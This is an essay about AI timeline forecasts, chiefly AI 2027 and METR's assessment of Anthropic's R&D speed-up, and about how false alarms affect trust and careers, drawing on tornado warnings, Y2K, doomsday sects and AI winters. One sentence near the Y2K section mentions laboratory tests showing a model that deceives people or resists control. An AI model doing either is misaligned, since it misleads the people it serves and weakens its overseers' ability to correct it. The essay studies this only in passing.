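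Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, pointed out a serious weakness behind the overall score. The group itself estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and the higher scores came mainly from benchmarks and data-centre construction. This was a strong objection, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. One of the forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. That is some evidence that the systems are useful, though customers may pay for AI that does nothing to speed up research.

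By August the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was also close, since one analysis put the gap at seven months. But the Chinese government had not merged its AI companies into one national project, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026. OpenBrain's real counterparts also had weaker security than OpenBrain has in the scenario.

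The largest error was about public attention, which showed no increase in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues felt people were talking about AI much more than a year earlier and wondered whether they had picked a bad measure. They may have, but people who work on AI all day are poorly placed to judge how much everyone else thinks about it.

The August update also changed what the dates meant. Until then, some of the forecasters had allowed for governments slowing AI down, while others had assumed that they would not. From August, all the dates assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically possible. The group stated this condition in advance, as the American fusion planners did in 1976. The change makes the dates clearer, but older and newer ones are not quite comparable. The group wants a slowdown, which is the subject of its later scenario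 *AI 2040*, and if one happens, nobody will be able to test the forecast.

### Anthropic's own date

Anthropic also named a date. In March 2025, a month before Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their scenario, it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. Unlike the scenario's date, this was a company's stated expectation about a product it was trying to build.

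In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt examined Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions. He therefore defined "powerful AI" more exactly and worked out what would have to happen along the way for the forecast to be on track. He put the chance that the forecast would come true at about 6%.

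In December 2026, the first part of Anthropic's window is nearly over, and the rest will pass within a few months. Even the November forecasts from Lifland and his colleagues make success by then look doubtful, since a 35–65% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 implies a much smaller chance in the first few months of that year. However, their definition of AGI covers virtually all cognitive tasks, while Anthropic's covers most fields. The company could therefore say it had met its forecast when others would say it had not.

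Greenblatt's low estimate may prove right even though he underestimated progress in other ways. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that AI could manage far longer software tasks than he had expected if the results were easy to check. He had expected its time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's standard tasks, but it was around 20 times as long, and possibly well over 100. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he had also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

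### METR's report on Anthropic

Kokotajlo and his colleagues returned to 2027 mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included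 every developer's models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, then AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Using this figure, Lifland and colleagues found that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of their scenario. Nine months earlier, it had been one of the measures furthest behind.

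Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. In August he had been struck that three methods of forecasting an automated coder gave nearly the same date, and the group had felt somewhat more confident as a result. The methods may have agreed partly because the same people chose their inputs.

### Why the speed-up is hard to interpret

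Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argued that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. AI improves because companies use more computing power to train it and because researchers find better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. She allows a range of two to three times.
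2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so they need still more labour to keep up the faster pace. This brings the answer to roughly ten times.

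Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's result surprisingly well. If she is right and the gains compound, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people have gone too far. Cotra's second step assumes that computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend, but a company whose researchers had become more productive would surely give them more computers to experiment with. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the growth of experimental computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

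He also doubts the staff polls. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical respondent was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast. That figure slightly understates AI's effect because it leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and the two companies may differ. Still, asking researchers what they would give up is probably a better guide than asking them to guess how many times faster AI makes them.

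Tadepalli's most important objection is about the last stage of the forecast. Many people who expect AGI to take decades accept that AI may become very good at AI research, where results are relatively easy to check. They think it will struggle with work that is hard to check or for which little data exists, so METR's findings on how AI speeds up AI research give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals in public models, which would be odd if the company with the best internal AI were pulling away. This resembles the argument Sacks made in 2025.

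Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Neither Cotra nor the AI 2027 forecasters could examine it, so people are revising their timelines partly on trust.

Anthropic has moved closer to METR's view. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In August the company did not think it had crossed the early warning level for that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had. In early November, Anthropic told potential investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold,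 because of what it expected from future models. This admission is more credible than an ordinary boast because it brings extra safety obligations, although a company selling shares may want to appear fast.

It is therefore too early to call the forecasts vindicated or refuted. The scenario's main events are set in 2027, which has not begun. AI seems to be speeding up AI research, as AI 2027 predicted, and perhaps sooner than it predicted. Kokotajlo and his critics disagree about whether the speed-up will continue, and whether it will lead from better AI research to an AI that can do everything else. A year's data from one company cannot settle those questions.

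### What revising in public achieved

Kokotajlo and his colleagues did most of what people ask of honest forecasters. They said what they expected, kept a record, corrected errors that a hostile critic found, and changed their dates in both directions. The record let them show how the newspapers had misread them, but it also made the headlines possible, because they had published a median that others could see move.

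In 2025 the public heard one date and then a later one, without the distinctions between a most likely year and a median, between one forecaster's numbers and another's, or between an AI that automates coding and one that can do everything. The group was partly responsible, because it displayed Lifland's numbers on a site that people associated with Kokotajlo. It has now taken a similar risk with its November update. In the full title, the group says it looks as though the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", but in the text it gives AGI at most a 65% chance of arriving by the end of that year.

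People who follow AI closely seem to have kept reading the group's work after the revisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treated the November update as one of the two most prominent reactions to METR's report. He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not and worried that some people were overreacting, but he dismissed the earlier misses: "Past predictive failures are not what is important." Tadepalli attacked the group's assumptions. He also called people's recent updates "suspiciously asymmetric". That charge fits some readers better than it fits Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had spent most of 2025 moving their dates later.

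These are specialists, however, who had reasons to keep reading. There is much less evidence that the return to 2027 restored the forecasters' standing with officials or the general public, who had heard that the prediction had failed. It may be too early to see such an effect, since METR's report was less than a month old at the start of December.

Even if AGI arrived in 2027, that would not clearly show the value of revising forecasts. Kokotajlo would have been right when he chose that year in 2024, and each careful update through 2025 would have moved him further from the truth. People who never moved from 2027 would look wiser than he did, though they might just have been stubborn. If AGI came at the end of 2030 instead, his January 2026 median would be almost exactly right, but critics could still quote the title of the November update.

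## Does a false alarm cost the warner an audience?

Forecasters may publish probabilities, but many listeners remember a date and notice when it passes. It is possible to calculate how much less they should then trust the forecaster, but harder to establish how much their trust actually falls. The best evidence on the actual drop comes from weather warnings.

### What a missed date should cost

Suppose someone warns of a disaster this year. A listener thinks the warner's stated risk is as likely to be right as a much lower figure of 2%. The year ends without the disaster.

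If a warner puts the risk of an event this year at 20%, a quiet year has an 80% chance by that estimate, compared with 98% if the true risk is 2%. After a quiet year, a listener weighing these two estimates should multiply the odds that the warner was right by 0.80/0.98, which lowers them by about 18%. If the warner had said 90%, the multiplier would be 0.10/0.98, and the odds would fall about tenfold.

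| What the listener heard | Odds multiplied by | Her confidence in the warner, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| "20%" | 0.82 | 45% |
| "50%", as with a median date | 0.51 | 34% |
| "90%" | 0.10 | 9% |
| "It will happen" (taken as 99%) | 0.01 | 1% |

The problem arises in the last row, where a listener hears both "20%" and "90%" as "it will happen." When it doesn't happen, the listener blames both warners equally, and the careful one loses almost all his credibility even though he gave an 80% chance that it wouldn't. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) imagines villagers who make this mistake. They dismiss the boy when no wolf comes and give up their precautions, and eventually a wolf does come.

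A listener who takes the stated probabilities into account can forgive many warnings that don't come true. If the risks are unrelated, eleven failed warnings of 20% should reduce her trust in a warner about as much as one failed warning of 90%. She should also keep worrying after the 90% warning fails. If the danger is the same next year, she should put it at about 10%, because there is still a 9% chance that the warner's 90% estimate was right.

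### What happens after false tornado alarms

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used data on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas by their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher meant 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries, depending on how they measured the ratio.

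Deaths are an indirect sign that people ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people soon after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked them directly what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of sheltering, rather than doing nothing, by about 39%.

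Strangely, these people did not seem to know their warnings were unreliable. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. Perhaps people learn from a few false alarms without keeping count. Or the counties may have differed in some way the researchers did not measure. The response rate of only 11% is another reason for caution.

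A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess it. They mainly felt relieved and grateful after a false alarm.

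People like to think of themselves as sensible, so what they say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did last month. The data on deaths and the telephone interviews probably deserve more weight, and they suggest that false alarms make some people slower to take cover. None of the three studies suggests that a whole audience stops listening.

Lim and colleagues cite research in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters have become more reluctant to issue warnings. They now raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less notice. Simmons told the newspaper that cutting false alarms had merit, but his study with Sutter suggested that forecasters could not save lives by trading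 one kind of error for the other.

### Does it help to give a probability?

If listeners hear a warning as a certainty, the obvious remedy is to tell them the odds. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this and analysed results from 354 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised most of the students when to salt. LeClerc made it more cautious for some groups than for others, so the share of its warnings that were false alarms ranged from 53% to 68%.

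Trust rose as false alarms fell, but only from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. Students also followed the least cautious advice less closely than the moderately cautious advice, perhaps because too many freezing nights had come without a warning.

Half of the groups that received advice also saw the probability of freezing. Among students whose computer used the correct 20% threshold, seeing it lowered the average expected cost of a night from about $1,050 to $991 and made them more likely to follow the advice. Raising the threshold to 30%, without giving probabilities, made no significant difference to cost, trust or how often students followed the advice. LeClerc concluded that adding probabilities works better than cutting false alarms, but the higher threshold had cut them only from 64% to 60%, which few students would have noticed. He and his supervisor later published the experiment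 as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015).

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had 240 students choose in each of 100 rounds whether to pay a fixed cost or risk a larger loss. Some saw the probability of a loss, some saw a flat recommendation, and others saw both or neither. False alarms damaged the flat recommendations more than the probabilities, which Bolton and Katok attributed to the recommendations' "false certainty". Showing both kept most of the benefits of each.

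But giving people an honest probability can make them less likely to act. In an earlier version of the road experiment, LeClerc looked at nights when the chance of freezing was about 17–23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile. Students who saw that number salted less often than students who saw only a predicted temperature. They apparently thought a one-in-five risk was worth taking. Someone who warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore keep her credibility but fail to get anyone to act.

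De Witte reports in *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* that Americans trusted climate scientists' predictions more when the scientists were specific about the uncertainty, but that trust fell when the scientists admitted that other, unknown factors could come into play. This is a problem for AI forecasters, because much of their uncertainty is about things nobody has thought of.

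### The fear of looking foolish

Warners expect their audience to blame them, and this affects whether they speak at all. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a virus would emerge and kill millions. They were less willing to warn the public under their own names than anonymously (4.6 versus 5.3 on a seven-point scale). In another, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than for warning of a more likely but moderate harm.

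People who issue warnings have some reason to worry about false alarms. When participants, including judges and lawyers, considered imaginary cases, they thought a warning was less justified if the disaster did not happen, even though the warner could not have known. But people blamed a warner less, and trusted her more, if she had said how likely she thought the disaster was. A real official who has spent $10 billion on an unused vaccine might be less forgiving. Still, the results suggest that at least some listeners give a warner credit for stating a probability.

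### What happens when experts change their advice

Most of this research concerns failed predictions rather than forecasters who moved a date before it arrived. The closest experiments come from the COVID-19 pandemic. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, gave 300 Canadians and Americans short accounts of official advice that stressed either its consistency or how it had changed, such as officials advising against masks and later recommending them. Those who read about the changes thought less of the scientists and officials, and the Canadians among them were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app.

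A second experiment, with 1,399 people, tested a remedy. Some participants first read a message that explained that advice changes because the evidence improves, and asked them to imagine being a public health official. For these participants, reading about changes did not lower their opinion of the authorities.

AI forecasters could easily do the same by saying at publication that they expect to revise their dates and why. *AI 2027* instead added a note months later. It is less clear how long the effect of such a message lasts. Participants in the experiment read it just before they read about the changes, whereas readers of an AI forecast might see a revision a year later, when they have forgotten the message.

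Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI timelines. Surveys often measure whether people worry about AI, but none appears to have followed the same people to see whether a missed date changed their trust in those who warn about it. Any estimate of how much credibility AI safety organisations would lose is therefore an inference from research on other subjects.

### Why AI is not like the weather

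The average county in Lim's surveys had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, and official records show which warnings preceded a tornado, though few residents keep count. Warnings about advanced AI concern something that has never happened and might happen only once, and it may not be clear whether they are right until the harm occurs. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), the philosopher Huw Price similarly notes that catastrophic risks from new technology are likely to be novel, rare and hard to study, so scientists who raise them have to speculate and may face disapproval for it.

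After a false tornado alarm, people in Alabama may trust the forecaster less, but they still believe tornadoes exist and fear them. A missed AI date can also add to people's doubts about the danger itself, so false alarms could do more damage in AI than in meteorology.

Precautions against AI are also much more burdensome than an hour in the basement. Hurricanes are a better comparison because evacuation is expensive. The evidence from hurricanes is fairly encouraging. LeClerc cites field research that found most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

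Carnation, a Washington state town below a dam, is a less encouraging case. Its dam-failure siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she admitted that waiting was probably the wrong decision. A burst dam resembles an AI catastrophe more closely than a tornado does, because it would be rare and devastating. But Carnation's false alarms came from faulty equipment, which gave residents good reason to trust the siren less. They might have been more patient with warnings from an engineer who had seen a real crack in the dam.

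### How many false alarms are worth it?

*How much should the ideal person cry wolf* notes that a wolf attack is much worse than a wasted trip up the hill. If it is a hundred times worse, the essay argues, preventing one is worth up to 99 false alarms. It concludes that people should score warners on long track records instead of treating a single unfulfilled warning as a disgrace.

This assumes that the villagers still come at the hundredth alarm. A reader replying to the essay pointed out that they may have less at stake than the shepherd. Suppose a wolf would harm the shepherd a hundred times as much as a false alarm would, but would harm the villagers only ten times as much as a false alarm would. He should raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 1%, and they should come only when they think it is above 10%. If the chance is 5%, it is rational for him to warn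 them and for them to stay home, even if they all believe that number.

People who believe the same warning about AI probably still disagree about whether to act on it. A campaigner who counts the loss of all future generations will think a small risk justifies great expense. A minister who has to find the money this year, and may be out of office before anyone knows who was right, will want a higher probability. If the minister does nothing, the campaigner may conclude that nobody believes her, when they actually disagree about how large a risk justifies the expense, which a better track record would not settle.

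### Have people in AI safety cried wolf?

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards, one researcher who shared their concern worried that the campaign to raise the alarm had succeeded too early. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. He expected that by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and that the alarm of 2023 would look a bit silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would then be hard to win back, just as the danger was becoming serious. He advised saying plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and staying on good terms with critics of AI's present harms, who might look right in the meantime.

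Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so the warnings would seem more reasonable each year even without a disaster. Some objected that impressive AI is also useful, and that people who use it every day without coming to harm may decide the worriers were wrong.

So far the optimistic reply has held up better. AI has improved quickly, and in October 2026 the British government was still increasing its AI Security Institute's funding. But 2028 has not arrived, and three years of rapid progress hardly test the fear, which was about a long wait in which nothing terrible happens.

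Critics often said that AI safety advocates had predicted disasters that never came, but seldom quoted the predictions. In early 2025 another writer in the field publicly asked for specific predictions of catastrophe that had proved false, and received no clear example from a prominent figure. Neither the 2023 extinction statement nor that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause gave a date for catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misuse such as disinformation, rather than global catastrophe.

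Some proposals instead called for strict rules on models that now look harmless. Asking for precautions is different from predicting disaster, just as people wear seat belts without expecting to crash. But listeners who hear "20%" as "it will happen" may also hear "regulate this model" as "this model will kill us".

The search was informal, and most of the people who saw the request were probably sympathetic, but its conclusion still seems right about prominent advocates up to that point. Their clean record may not protect them, because White House officials dismissed near-term forecasts of AGI before the forecast dates had passed, and most listeners do not check the record. For the same reason, a clean record may not stop bold forecasters from damaging the reputations of cautious ones, as Toner fears.

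The same writer conceded that if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within ten years at most, it would be fair to say that the AI safety community had cried wolf. Few people who warn about AI have said what would count against them, and this concession at least gives critics a date by which to judge the warnings.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Heeding a warning can make it look like a false alarm. Programmers had long saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. Some spent more than a decade correcting this before the public took much notice. A UN-backed international centre tracked countries' progress, and the United States and Russia worked together to stop faulty early-warning systems from setting off a nuclear war. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people decided there had never been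 a serious problem.

The millennium bug caused real errors. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had properly corrected miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries relied less on old computer systems and benefited from software that others had already repaired. The danger was probably serious, and some of the spending was probably wasted.

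The quiet start to 2000 could not settle whether the Y2K danger had been real. Suppose a quiet day was 95% likely if the danger was real and engineers had fixed it, and 98% likely if the danger had always been exaggerated. A quiet day should then have lowered the odds in the warners' favour by only about 3%. Engineers could get much better evidence beforehand by setting an unrepaired computer's clock forward and watching what happened.

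AI safety researchers can do something similar by showing in a laboratory test that a model deceives people or resists control. However, such a test shows only that the model can misbehave, and predicting a catastrophe from that requires a much longer argument. The engineers of the 1990s also knew how to fix the fault and exactly when it would take effect.

Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked, so listeners are right to be suspicious. The claim is more believable if the warner said beforehand which precautions would lower the risk, and by how much, and people then took those precautions. If a government ignores a warning about AI and nothing happens, the warner cannot claim that the warning prevented harm.

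## Who stays in a field when the date passes?

Once a warning's date has passed, people who work in the field cannot forget it as easily as listeners can, because they may have bet years of their careers on it. A popular idea from psychology is that such people become more committed when a prophecy fails. The idea comes from a study of a flying saucer group in 1954, and much of that study now looks wrong.

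### The flood that never came

Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe, to see what would happen when the saucers did not come.

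The psychologists thought that people who had given up a job or a reputation for a belief could not easily drop it. When it failed, these people would explain the failure away and look for converts, whose agreement would make the belief feel safer. The psychologists expected this only if believers were deeply convinced, had done things that were hard to undo, and had other believers around them. The believers' prediction also had to be specific, and its failure undeniable.

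According to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Dorothy Martin received a message early on 21 December that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and her followers, who had been avoiding reporters, began telephoning them. Leon Festinger, who co-wrote the book, published his theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957, and the case became its most famous illustration.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's papers, some of which a University of Michigan library had only recently unsealed. Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due, so there was no sudden burst of recruiting for the theory to explain. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her chief followers, got her prophecy into a magazine in September, and later lost his job at a university health centre for promoting her teachings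 too aggressively. Riecken wrote in his notes on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

The observers also helped produce the behaviour they had predicted. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, they made up about a third of the group. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out, and begged Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had vanished. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

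The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up. She went on teaching for decades, but Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of her later messages.

Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in aliens and psychic messages. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to this, because their commitment to such beliefs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies that only belief in the failed prophecy counts. That is fair as a test of Festinger's claim, but it matters less for understanding who stays. Martin gave up the date but stayed in the flying saucer world, much as some investors gave up on hydrogen cars but still wanted clean transport.

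The theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on this one case. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who studies dissonance, argues in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* that many other experiments support it, and that Festinger never said belief always grows stronger after a failure or stays that way. Those experiments are also disputed. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that many laboratories repeated a standard one and did not get the result the theory predicts.

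### What happened in other groups

Researchers have since watched other groups wait for the end of the world. In 1962, the psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Christian group in which 103 of 135 people stayed in fallout shelters for 42 days. They came out with their faith intact but did not try to win converts.

There is a fuller record of a small Montana sect that had split from the Baha'i faith. Its leader, Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) found that the group met all of Festinger's conditions. Members had built shelters they could not afford, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen.

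Recruiting stopped after the date passed. About 80 people had come to the sect's communal meal the night before, but only 36 came to the next one in May, and 11 in late September. Members spoke of "burn-out", having spent their money and energy on a single day. Yet after six months, Balch and colleagues found only four believers in the main group who had given up their faith in Jensen, although three of them had been central figures. In the distant branches in Arkansas, Colorado and Wyoming, nearly everyone did.

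Jensen and his deputy had made twenty predictions by 1995. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) report that the two leaders never seemed disheartened, but ordinary members gradually stopped preparing. They began making excuses before each date as well as after it, and put their effort into committees and a local television show. By 1996 the researchers could find only one member who still cared much about the predictions.

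*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that most groups die after a failed prophecy, and that scholars have overestimated survival because dead groups are harder to find. Kelly thinks groups do better relying on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations.

The cases give little reason to think that a failed prediction usually makes people more committed, as is popularly claimed. Some people do go on believing, at least for a while, and they are good at finding reasons to. Leaders seem to hold on longest, and in Jensen's sect, people with friends in the group held on longer than people far away.

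A research field is also very different from a small sect. Martin's followers had one prophet and one date, whereas researchers disagree about dates, and many never believe the popular one. They can also judge progress by experiments. Most researchers are paid, so whether they stay can depend on their jobs as well as their beliefs. A fusion engineer who has lost hope may stay because he has a permanent job, and one who still believes may leave because her grant has ended.

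### AI careers after the boom

The collapse of the 1980s AI boom is the best case because people worked on AI in both universities and companies. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that he has seen no evidence that established AI professors moved to other parts of computer science in large numbers, or that universities dropped their AI courses. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs. Total attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

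Haigh reports only that he has not seen professors leave, which is weaker evidence than a count. Conference attendance is also an uncertain guide to careers. Many of the missing attendees were probably company employees whose firms had closed their AI groups, or who still did similar work but whose employers would no longer pay for the trip.

Still, the pattern is to be expected from how universities pay people. Suppose a department has ten professors with permanent posts, and 40 students and postdocs who are paid from grants and stay for four years each. Ten new people join each year. If the grants halve, the department can keep everyone already there for their full term and take only five new people a year. After four years it has the same ten professors but only 20 students and postdocs. It has shrunk by 40% without anyone resigning or losing a job.

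When a slip leads to cuts, they therefore tend to affect first the people who have not yet joined the field, then people in temporary posts, and only much later professors. The damage is easy to miss because lists of people who left do not include students who chose another subject. It can also last longer than the cuts, since someone who did not start a doctorate in 1990 was not available to run a laboratory in 2005.

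According to Romero Talamás, fusion lost experienced staff as well as newcomers. Perhaps more of its researchers worked on large machines that depended on annual funding, and few professors can keep a tokamak running without it.

### The same work under other names

Some people stayed by changing what they called their work. Programmers who had built expert systems in companies could no longer get resources under that label. The rules that drove those systems reappeared in the 1990s as "business logic". Senator (2026) says in *Implications for AI Research* that during AI winters researchers leave "AI" out of their funding proposals, or use substitutes such as "machine intelligence" and "decision support".

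Senator also counted words in the titles of papers at an annual conference for AI systems already in use. By his figures, "expert" and "knowledge" appeared in about half the titles from 1989 to 1993, and in about a quarter from 1994 to 1996. By then, expert systems had already vanished from the titles at the main research conference. The two conferences differed partly because papers about applications now had their own conference, and partly because people with a working system had less need to hide that it was an expert system.

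Neural networks are the most famous example of AI under another name, though only partly because of the AI winter. These programs, loosely modelled on brain cells, learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Frank Rosenblatt built an early one in the late 1950s. By the 1980s AI's leaders had defined their subject as reasoning with symbols, and their textbooks left neural networks out. People who worked on neural networks were often in engineering or psychology departments and called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning. They were therefore already outside AI when it fell into disgrace, and had little reason to join it afterwards.

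Working under a name other than AI turned out well for some researchers. Neural network researchers started their own conference in 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main AI meeting. In 2011, the chairman of Europe's leading AI conference tried to recruit machine learning specialists for his programme committee, but few were interested. An IBM group that made great progress in speech recognition by training on huge amounts of text did not call its work AI either.

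A new generation may not know that an idea once failed. As a student in 1994, Haigh interviewed the professor in charge of AI at Manchester University, who listed neural networks as the field's most recent success. Computer scientists in the 1970s had considered neural networks old and discredited.

### Room for other ideas

The loss of confidence in expert systems also reduced the influence of the people who had decided what counted as AI. Rodney Brooks, who thought robots should react to the world directly instead of planning every step from an internal model, became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997. Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning with probabilities became central to the field, and the textbook that was standard from 1995 onwards gave them special attention. By the early 2010s the field had about a dozen important conferences, whereas two general ones had once dominated.

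These ideas predate the slump. Pearl was working on his in the mid-1980s, and the paper that showed how to train neural networks with several layers appeared in 1986, at the peak of the boom. Once the slump came, rivals of the old approach found it easier to get a hearing, though not necessarily money, and neural networks stayed on the margins for another two decades.

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote that paper, had studied AI at Edinburgh in the 1970s, when Lighthill's report was harming research there. He later moved from the United States to Canada, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence, and built a group in Toronto. In 2012 he and two students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, which helped start the present boom.

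Hinton's persistence is an example of the problem Kelly found with sects. People remember Hinton because he was right. Other researchers spent the same years on artificial life, which tried to build a science of evolving computer programs. That field largely faded, and its researchers are rarely cited as models of patience.

### People who work on AI safety

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people leave AI safety each year, or why. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, has said that about 80% of its former participants now work in the field. That is encouraging, but MATS has an interest in reporting a high figure, and the figure does not show whether more people left when forecasts slipped in 2025. The rest of the evidence is mostly interviews and individual stories.

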